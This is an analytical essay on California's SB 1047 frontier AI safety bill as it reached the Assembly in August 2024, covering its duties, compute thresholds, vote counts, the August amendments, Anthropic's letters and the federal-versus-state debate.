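# SB 1047 before the California Assembly, August 2024

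## What the bill required and how it reached the Assembly floor

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about the risk that the most expensive AI models might cause or enable a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required developers of such models to write and follow a safety plan, test each model before putting it to use, keep the means to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

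The Assembly Appropriations Committee sent the bill to the floor on 15 August with large amendments. According to THE Journal, in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the floor vote could take place as early as 20 August and had to take place by 31 August. In the third week of August, Newsom had still not said whether he would sign the bill.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news on his blog, thought Newsom's silence on the bill mattered more than anything else in the dispute. In *AI #78: Some Welcome Calm*, he wrote that the public arguments counted only "to the extent they influence this one person". He thought the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it and would fail if he didn't, because the Legislature never overrides a veto. A hint from Newsom might even stop the bill from reaching his desk. Most of the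 post is about other things, but four sections cover Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill as former Speaker of the US House, the changes that the AI company Anthropic had requested, the reactions to the amendments, and the overall politics. Mowshowitz openly supported the bill and had already published a guide answering objections to it. He also tells readers that a few anonymous donors fund much of his work and have never tried to steer it. The post is best read as informed advocacy, though it quotes the other side at length.

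### What a developer would have had to do

The text reached its final form on 22 August, and the duties below come from the enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Nearly all of them fell on the developer of a "covered model", a class that the bill defined by training compute and cost. They all served to prevent "critical harm", which had four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
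- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's exclusions considerably narrowed which harms counted. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public library. It also did not count if the model was one component of larger software and had not materially added to that software's ability to do damage. The harm also had to result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

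Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as state intelligence services. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting training and all copies of the model under its control. Fortune (2024) called this a kill switch, which is fair as long as the term is not taken to cover copies that others had downloaded. The developer also had to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

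The central document was the safety and security protocol, or SSP. The bill let the developer choose its own tests but required it to write down which protections it would use, how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for other people later modifying the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The SSP had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it, and a senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the SSP, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legal confidentiality, and show the Attorney General the full text on request.

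A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. A company that wanted to use an unreleased model for its own office work would also have had to do the assessment first.

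From 1 January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The developer would have tested its own models, and the auditor would have checked whether it had met its duties under the bill, though Fortune wrote that the bill called for third-party testing. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

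Developers had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting without a user's request. Anthropic had asked for fifteen days. Mowshowitz explains that the bill kept the 72-hour deadline because it matched the existing rule for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and that no one had made a good case for treating the two differently.

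Anthropic also failed to remove the duties on large computing clusters. These applied to data centres with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days at full speed. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

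The whistleblower protections reached further than the rest of the bill. Employees could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the rules, or that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the employer had broken no law. Corporate officers counted as employees, as did contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update the person who complained every month.

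The bill also provided for two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the industry and experts on weapons and AI safety, would approve the regulations and guidance of the state's Government Operations Agency. A consortium would design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill called for a plan by January 2026 but did not build or fund the cluster, and even the planning provision would take effect only once a state budget provided money for it.

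The Attorney General could enforce the act in court, with penalties that rose with the cost of the compute used in training.

### The thresholds in numbers

Until 2027, the bill would cover a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $150 million would be covered, but if the same training cost $80 million, the model would not be covered and its developer would have no obligations under the act.

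The bill measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training started, whatever the developer had actually paid, so a company that owned its chips gained no advantage. The same compute could cost so much less for the second model only if its training began after market prices had fallen. The price works out at 75 cents per 10^18 operations for the first model and 40 cents for the second. At exactly one dollar, the compute and cost tests coincide. Below a dollar, the cost test decides whether the act applies, and at 40 cents a model needs more than 2.5×10^26 operations to be covered. Falling compute prices would therefore have raised the effective threshold over time, because the bill adjusted the dollar figures only for inflation. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency was to reset the compute figures by regulation, but it had no power to lower the $100 million threshold.

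In August 2024, the bill may well have covered no existing models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in a comment reprinted by Mowshowitz that no model trained with more than 10^26 operations had yet appeared.

The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the full set of duties as its developer.

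If the fine-tuning costs $5 million instead, the firm is not a developer and has no such duties. The bill seems designed to leave responsibility with the company that trained the original model, by requiring it to take care with "covered model derivatives." But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the $5 million job. This looks like a drafting slip, and it probably would not have freed the original developer of responsibility, because the developer's SSP had to deal with the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning of any size, and harm that the original model "materially enabled" counted as critical harm. A court might have had to settle the point.

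### From February to the floor vote

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and it passed through three Senate committees with no votes against it. The dates and counts below come from FastDemocracy's legislative history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | |
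| 21 May | Senate passage | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, with amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passage | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurrence in the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Delivery to the governor | |
| 29 September | Veto | |

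Opposition to the bill grew as it advanced, even though the August amendments had weakened it. One senator voted against it in May, and nine did in August. The bill had met a friendlier reception in its early committee stages. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies said they believed in the technology but feared, among other things, losing control of it.

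Steve Bennett presented the bill on the Assembly floor for Wiener. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Floor* (2024), shows only four other members speaking on it, all in favour. Two of them, Jim Wood and Al Muratsuchi, said that they did not know much about AI or did not fully understand it. In closing, Bennett answered the bill's critics, not always accurately. He told members that the bill concerned a model only while it was in its developer's control. That was true of the shutdown duty and the incident reports, but the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards extended to derivatives in other people's hands. He also said the bill created CalCompute, when it created only a plan for it.

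News reports of the result disagree with the table above. Fortune and the Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), both gave the vote as 41 to 9, repeating the count the chair announced. Bennett had told members that he thought it was "a close bill", and the transcript supports this. The chair called for votes eight times, when three was usual that day, and closed the roll at 41 ayes, the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat house.

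The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) gives the official count, 48 ayes and 16 noes, and lists the members by name. The Assembly's rules for the session, as introduced (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), let a member who missed a vote add theirs later the same day if the outcome does not change. Chris Micheli (2024) describes the same practice in the California Globe. Votes added this way almost certainly account for the seven extra on each side. The totals for other bills that afternoon grew in the same way. For a tribal housing bill, the chair announced 55 to 0, and the Journal records 77 to 0.

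The Journal's 48–16 is the count to use. A count of 41–16 would combine the announced ayes with the final noes. The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives 49–15. Both that count and the Journal's total 64 votes, so perhaps a member switched from aye to no after the release went out, which the rules also allow.

### Polls, and the governor

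Supporters argued that the public was with them. Mowshowitz writes that a large majority of Californians supported the bill, and that tech workers backed it by roughly 65 to 25, about the same as other college graduates. He used the second figure to rebut a commentator who had described the fight as one against the whole software sector. But he does not give the pollster, the sponsor, or the question. These are serious omissions for such a technical bill, since few respondents can have known the text and most would have been judging the pollster's description. The same caution applies to another figure that circulated, 82 percent support for the bill's "core provisions", because people can like a summary of a provision but dislike the statute, or dislike the summary but like the statute. The polls make it hard to believe that tech workers were solidly opposed, but they support little beyond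 that.

None of this bound Newsom. Mowshowitz had guessed that a hostile governor could keep the bill from reaching his desk, but this was not tested because Newsom did not reveal his intentions. The Los Angeles Times still called his decision unclear after the final vote. The vote counts supported Mowshowitz's view of the veto. An override requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, even after the late additions.

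## Reasonable care and enforcement before harm

The Appropriations Committee's amendments of 15 August lowered the standard developers had to meet and made the state wait longer before it could fine them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024).

Earlier drafts required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a critical harm. The amended bill instead required reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, which means the caution a prudent person would use in the same circumstances. Some opponents had read "reasonable assurance" as requiring proof that nothing could ever go wrong. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz rejects that reading but agrees that the new standard is more relaxed. He adds that everyone already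 owes a duty of reasonable care under the common law, and that this duty balances the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent.

Before the amendments, the Attorney General could seek large fines for a violation that had hurt nobody. Afterwards, a developer faced a fine only if its violation caused actual harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The committee also removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office to oversee these models, and gave its main duties to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would also be able to set binding rules for auditors, whom the Division could only have advised.

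Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Fortune described this as replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. Calvin's more careful account is that the bill created no new crime, but existing law on false documents filed with public agencies still applied. The amendments also set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. Only a firm's own spending counted towards the floor, so a firm could download an open model without finding out how much others had spent on it.

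### How a court would have judged a developer

The bill named four factors for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its SSP, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the SSPs of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The bill called all four "relevant but not conclusive".

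If a model materially enabled a biological attack, and its developer had not tested for that risk when every other leading company had, the comparison would count heavily against the developer. A company that had matched its rivals' precautions and followed its own safety plan would have a good defence, but a court could still find the whole industry careless.

For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the market price of the compute used to train the model. For later violations, it was 30 percent. A developer that trained a model with $150 million of compute could therefore be fined up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for later ones, far less than the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. The other remedies were a larger threat, since the Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and victims could still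 sue for themselves.

### What the state could still do before harm

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask for injunctive relief, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The bill did not make that relief conditional on harm. A judge might have ordered a company to follow its own SSP, repair its security or hold back a release. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, wrote incorrectly that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, made much the same error after the veto.

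Such an order would have been hard to get because, as Calvin explains, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar that was "high but reachable when truly necessary". The amendments also removed the explicit mention of shutting down or deleting a model as remedies, but the court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate.

Even the fines did not require a catastrophe, because the bill's list of harms included bodily harm to a single person and the theft of property. On a plain reading, a developer whose poor security let someone steal its model's weights could have faced a fine before anyone misused them. Auditors and the operators of computing clusters could face fines with no harm at all, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations. But the state had lost the power to fine a developer for a dangerous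 lapse that had not yet caused harm and was not about to.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had asked for much of this. On 23 July, it sent Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee, a letter headed "Support if Amended" (Anthropic, 2024). The company agreed that developers should write and publish SSPs and have a reason to make them work, but it objected to the state judging the contents in advance. It argued that AI safety was so young that best practice was still a subject of original research. Its own leaders had spent months on a similar policy, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities.

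Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Each company would choose its own precautions and would share liability for a catastrophe if its inadequate SSP had contributed to it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had failed to write, publish or carry out an SSP, had lied about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk.

The letter made six major requests and nine minor ones. Mowshowitz went through them after the amendments and gave these verdicts on the major ones:

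| Major request | Verdict | What the enrolled bill contained |
|---|---|---|
| Much narrower enforcement before harm | Mostly met | Injunctions for any violation |
| SSP quality as a factor in reasonable care | Met | Four factors, mostly about the SSP |
| No Frontier Model Division | Met | Main duties moved to an existing agency |
| No uniform pricing rules for compute and models | Met | No pricing rules |
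| No customer checks at computing clusters | Refused | Customer checks |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | Mostly met | Protection covering any AI model, and contractors |

Mowshowitz counted five of Anthropic's minor requests as met, three as partly met and one, a longer deadline for reporting incidents, as refused. Some of these marks were generous. He gave full credit for a national security exception, but the enrolled bill's definition of critical harm has no such exception. The bill has only a clause that lifts a developer's duties where they strictly conflict with a federal contract. The definition also keeps the catch-all for "other grave harms", which Anthropic had asked to remove in the same request.

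Mowshowitz thought no company could realistically expect a better result so late in the process, and he urged Anthropic to support the bill publicly. He would trust Anthropic less if it stayed neutral, and would regard its policy work as hostile to safety if it opposed the bill. But Anthropic had promised support only if the committee made every change, and had said that it "may or may not" support a bill with some of them.

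He had not yet seen the company's answer. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The heading now gave only the bill's number and author, without stating support, and Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Amodei saw three benefits in the bill. First, it would require companies to adopt SSPs and be honest about them, whereas at the time some had none and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public. Second, tying liability to the quality of the SSP would give developers a reason to prevent misuse by others. Third, it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models. He thought compliance was likely to be feasible for companies like his.

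Amodei still worried most that the old enforcement might return through the audits. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole section on developers' duties, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. He did not expect this to end badly, but he found the language ambiguous. He also called injunctive relief "a vector for overreach". He wrote that the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower protections "were not addressed".

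Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's version. Mowshowitz replied a few days later that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighting each request by how important he thought it was. His own scorecard can support either estimate, depending on how partly met requests are counted. He marked eight of the 15 requests as fully met, which is 53 percent. Counting each partly met request as half raises the total to 70 percent.

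They differed most clearly over whistleblowers, where Anthropic had the better case. Anthropic had asked that the bill protect only employees, and only when they reported false statements about an SSP or a failure to follow it. The enrolled bill still protected contractors and still covered warnings about any AI model. The amendments did exempt contractors from setting up their own complaint channels, so "not addressed" is too strong, but "mostly met" is a less accurate description of the bill.

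Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. In August 2024, Amodei had considered it a point in the bill's favour that each company could decide the details of its own safety and security protocol. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which relied on disclosure, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047.

### Whether deterrence is enough

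Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thought the committee had given away too much. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* (2024), he wrote that the state could now use the law only after something very bad had happened. He argued that a rich company might gamble, knowing that the disaster might never come and that the lawsuits would take years if it did. David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, thought the bill was now unlikely to reduce the danger much. Rob Eleveld, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, wrote that the technology lobby had "severely weakened" the bill but had not defeated it.

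These critics are right that deterrence works worst for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, a bigger one costs it nothing extra. A court also can't recall a model whose weights are already on the internet. Mowshowitz raises both problems in his guide and adds that there might be nobody left to sue. Anthropic doesn't answer these problems in its letters. Its July letter starts from the premise that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage these risks, and liability corrects this shortfall only up to what a company can lose.

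The amended bill still allowed an injunction before harm occurred, so critics are wrong to treat it as useless until then. But an injunction would have helped only if the Attorney General learned of the danger in time. Mowshowitz therefore put great weight on the published SSPs, the audits and the whistleblower protections, and defended the weakened bill mainly as a transparency law. Marcus also supported it, partly because of an argument he got from Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. Ramakrishnan argued that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, already applies to AI developers but can't deter people who don't know that it does.

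Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, which its own experience supports, and that a state that fixed the rules early would probably fix the wrong ones. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to stop a court from acting before harm occurs when a company's plan is plainly inadequate. Anthropic had already accepted such action against a company that ignored its own plan.

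The real disagreement is therefore about a company that publishes a poor SSP and follows it faithfully. The July proposal would make the state wait until the danger was imminent. The amended bill would let the Attorney General go to court at once, and a judge would decide whether the plan showed reasonable care. Amodei had grounds to worry about how different officials might use that power. But his own estimates weaken the case for waiting. He thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years and prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules.

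Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed the bill since its introduction, had hoped Anthropic's letter would lead to a compromise he could accept, but it did not. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he argued that the standards were still murky. He wrote that users could get around the safeguards of nearly all existing models and obtain instructions for a cyberattack, and that only a court could say whether those instructions were "precise" enough to count. His summary leaves out that the attack also had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Still, a developer had to judge the risk of such an attack before releasing its model, with no earlier cases to guide it.

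Ball feared that the bill would in practice impose strict liability, making a developer pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. He had understood Anthropic to be proposing that the SSP would largely determine whether a developer had taken reasonable care, whereas the final bill made it one consideration among several. In its July letter, Anthropic asked only that the SSP's quality be "a factor", so the committee seems to have granted its request. Ball also complained that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as a safeguard that makes a model perform worse. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care involves weighing exactly such trade-offs. He is right about the legal standard, but no court had yet weighed a model's performance against a small chance of mass casualties, and a developer could not have known how a court would rule.

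This dispute reflected a disagreement about what kind of product AI is. Ball asked readers to imagine a law from 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for major harms committed with their machines. Anthropic had used almost the same example in July to reach the opposite conclusion. It wrote that a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product, but a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse. The strength of that argument depends on how reliably the training works, and Ball's point about safeguards is evidence that it did not yet work reliably.

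His other objection was that the bill came too early. He wanted policy to respond to known facts, and did not think anyone had shown that AI was dangerous enough to justify the bill. He accepted that if AI became that dangerous, a law like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" to deal with the danger.

Others did change their minds, or at least soften their tone. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had worried that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown duty might in effect ban open models. He said recent versions had resolved both concerns, but he did not fully endorse the bill. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had thought the bill went too far, now called it "very reasonable". Charles Foster, an AI researcher, decided that it was "not a bad bill" and that he would usually prefer it to a randomly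 chosen alternative.

The title of Mowshowitz's post refers to this calm among independent commentators, and he chose which ones to quote. Since the amendments, he had not yet heard from Meta or from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he saw as leading the campaign against the bill. OpenAI came out against the bill the same week, and Representative Zoe Lofgren acknowledged the improvements but remained opposed.

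### Whether the bill would have ended open models

Critics most often said the bill would kill open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued this in an opinion piece for Fortune (2024) on 6 August, before the amendments. She objected to the "kill switch" and to holding the original developer liable for modified versions of its model, which she said would make developers "pull back and act defensively". Pelosi cited Li in opposing the bill.

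Others shared her concern. In June, the startup incubator Y Combinator had called the kill switch a "de facto ban on open-source AI development," GZERO Media reported. Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez, Matei Zaharia and 225 others signed an *Open Letter* (2024) asking Newsom to veto the bill, partly because they believed it would stifle open-source work.

Under the bill's text, the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so the complaint about the kill switch is mistaken. Marcus had already made this point to Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei* (2024). Mowshowitz went further and called the rule a special exemption for open models, since they are risky partly because developers cannot recall them.

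Li's point about modified copies is much harder to dismiss. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* (2024), said that developers of open models can't track the changes other people make. Yet the bill extended developers' duty of reasonable care to modified copies.

Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $150 million to train. A stranger spends $50,000, far below the fine-tuning threshold, to remove its safeguards, then uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The company is not automatically liable. The exclusion for publicly accessible information might apply. Even if it doesn't, the model must have materially enabled the attack, and a fine requires that the company's own violation caused the harm. Mowshowitz relied on these conditions in arguing that the bill left careful developers of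 open models alone.

The critics' best reply is that there may be no way to release a sufficiently capable open model carefully. Ball pointed out that anyone could remove the safeguards from an open model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a fault, but one that publishes them has to take all its precautions beforehand, against modifications it can't foresee. If no safeguard survives cheap fine-tuning, the only reasonable precaution may be to keep the weights private. The bill prohibited release where an unreasonable risk remained, so it would have effectively banned publishing the weights of such a model.

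Two other provisions would have made the developer's position worse. The developer would have had to tell the Attorney General each year how far its SSP might fall short of preventing critical harm, and Ball predicted that opponents of open models would use those statements against them. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so a developer could not have relied on the broad liability waivers that Ball credited with much of the success of open-source software.

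Mowshowitz accepted most of this reasoning and welcomed the result. He argued that if a company can't publish a model without negligently risking a catastrophe, it shouldn't publish it, and that existing law probably makes the company liable already. By his reasoning, the bill would restrict open models only to the extent that they were more dangerous than closed ones. But a developer would have to guess what a court would consider negligent, and a cautious one might withhold a model that the court would have allowed.

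## Whether a state should regulate frontier AI

Several of the bill's most powerful opponents said little about negligence or safety plans. They thought a state had no business passing such a law in the first place. Nancy Pelosi, the AI company OpenAI and eight California members of the US House of Representatives all took some version of this view in August 2024. Nobody laid the argument out step by step, but its premises are easy to reconstruct:

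1. Catastrophic misuse of AI is a matter of national security, which is a federal responsibility.
2. The people with the expertise to judge the risk work for federal agencies.
3. Laws that differ from state to state would burden developers.
4. Congress is going to act.

California should therefore leave the most advanced models, often called frontier models, to Washington.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about Congress. If the other three premises are true, a federal law would be better than a Californian one, and Wiener agreed that it would be. But they don't show that no law would be better than a Californian one, and in August 2024 there was no federal law to choose instead.

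### National security, expertise and the patchwork

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government could best manage the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also thought that nuclear and biological deterrence belonged at the federal level.

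Mowshowitz agreed that it would be better for Congress to deal with these risks, and replied that a federal law could supersede SB 1047 whenever Congress passed one. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, made the same point to the House members on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi thought that if they disliked what California was doing, they should use Congress's power to override state law, known as preemption.

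The bill required companies to take reasonable care, and negligence is already mostly a matter of state law. It also did not require California to deter anybody. The national security premise is stronger when applied to judging whether a particular model is dangerous, because federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons that a state auditor or a judge in Sacramento may never see.

Kwon's point about expertise was partly a warning that states would compete with the federal government for a small pool of specialists, leaving everyone with fewer. But the committee had just removed the Frontier Model Division, which would presumably have done much of the hiring. The bill also drew on federal expertise. Wiener (2024) explained in a letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill referred developers to standards from the National Institute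 of Standards and Technology (NIST) so that its requirements could change as the science did.

The "patchwork of state laws" that Kwon feared did not yet exist, since SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind. It would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Few companies would train a separate model for one state, so in practice the bill would have set a national rule. A single rule is easier to follow than fifty, but California's legislators would have been writing it for people in other states who could not vote them out, an objection Kwon could have pressed further.

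### Whether Congress would act

Pelosi pointed to a bipartisan House task force on AI led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo cited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published. Neither the task force nor the act required developers to test their models for catastrophic risks.

Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". That was an exaggeration, as in 2018 Congress exposed websites to liability for facilitating sex trafficking. But he was right that it had passed no general data privacy law, no law on the harms of social media beyond the ban, and no law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. California had legislated on all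 three. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Wiener replied to Pelosi that California had acted first in several fields and Congress had eventually followed. But Congress had still not followed in the examples given in the letter to Lofgren, so they support only the narrower conclusion that a state that waits for Congress may wait a very long time.

### Pelosi's statement

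In her statement of 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and presented this as the view of many in Congress. She cited Lofgren's concerns, a letter from the eight House members to Newsom, and Fei-Fei Li's warnings, but did not name a provision she objected to or a change that would satisfy her. Mowshowitz complained that her only argument was one from authority, and he was right. The statement may still have been useful to Newsom, who learned from it that the most powerful Democrat in San Francisco opposed the bill.

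Pelosi also wanted "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Mowshowitz was baffled that she used this to attack a bill that regulated only big tech. He was right about whom the bill regulated, but Li explained in her op-ed how it could still hurt small firms and universities, which rely on open models that large developers might stop publishing.

Pelosi probably did not want California to stay out of AI altogether. She hoped for legislation that would be "a model for the nation and the world" and recommended looking at the other AI proposals in Sacramento. Wiener had already listed nine of them for Lofgren and said that about 30 of the session's 50 or so AI bills were still pending. He explained that the Legislature considered such bills one at a time and did not expect any one of them to solve every problem.

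In 2018, Nancy Pelosi had stood beside Wiener to support his net neutrality bill, which she said would "lead the way in the rest of the country" (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). The cases differ, because the Trump administration had rolled back the federal net neutrality rules, whereas in 2024 she could point to a Democratic president working on AI. But she evidently had no objection in principle to California regulating a national industry.

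Wiener publicly answered Pelosi that his bill was "light-touch" and that every large AI company had already promised to do the tests the bill required, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Pelosi had appealed to the authority of Li, whom she called the "Godmother of AI", and Wiener also appealed to authority by citing its two "Godfathers", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill.

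Pelosi issued her statement the day after the committee passed the amendments, although Mowshowitz introduced it as coming "prior to the recent changes". Her staff may have drafted it earlier, and Li's op-ed did address the older text. But Pelosi still objected to the amended bill after the Assembly vote on 28 August, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

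Some of the bill's supporters focused on its opponents' financial interests. Mowshowitz reprinted a report that Pelosi had bought 10,000 shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth more than $1 million, on 26 July, and he described Andreessen Horowitz as Li's main funder. He did not know whether the shares had influenced Pelosi, and he did not think the bill would hurt Nvidia's share price. Neither is evidence that money changed anyone's position, and people with a financial interest can still be right about a bill.

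### OpenAI's letter

Kwon made a broader case than Pelosi. Besides citing national security, he argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China. He added that the choice between open and closed models was tied to export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. This is one of his better points, because a state can't control who downloads a model abroad.

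His economic predictions were weaker. He wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and he quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He gave no evidence for either claim. Moving its headquarters would not have exempted a company, because the bill applied to developers doing business in California wherever they were based. Wiener recalled that opponents of the state's privacy law had also predicted that companies would leave. A company could still have withheld its models from Californians, but it would have lost customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

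Kwon then turned to Congress, where he said lawmakers had introduced "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". He named three that OpenAI supported:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing and research;
- the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to computing and other resources for AI research;
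- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, which would pay for training and teaching.

As Kwon described them, none of these would have required a developer to do anything. They might have built the federal expertise he wanted, but they were no substitute for SB 1047.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right. Kwon mentioned the SSPs, the Attorney General's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected only to a state running them. He never said that an SSP was a bad idea or that the Attorney General had too much power. Wiener went too far in adding that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions to be "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had said only that the company supported the intent behind some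 of them.

A few days later, Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support the same bill as a federal law. Kwon had not said in his letter. If OpenAI objected only to California passing the bill, it should have been able to say yes.

OpenAI did support another California bill that month, AB 3211 by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, which would have required companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio so that people could identify them. That support is compatible with its opposition to SB 1047 because Kwon accepted in his letter that states could make "targeted" policies on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, while leaving frontier models to Washington.

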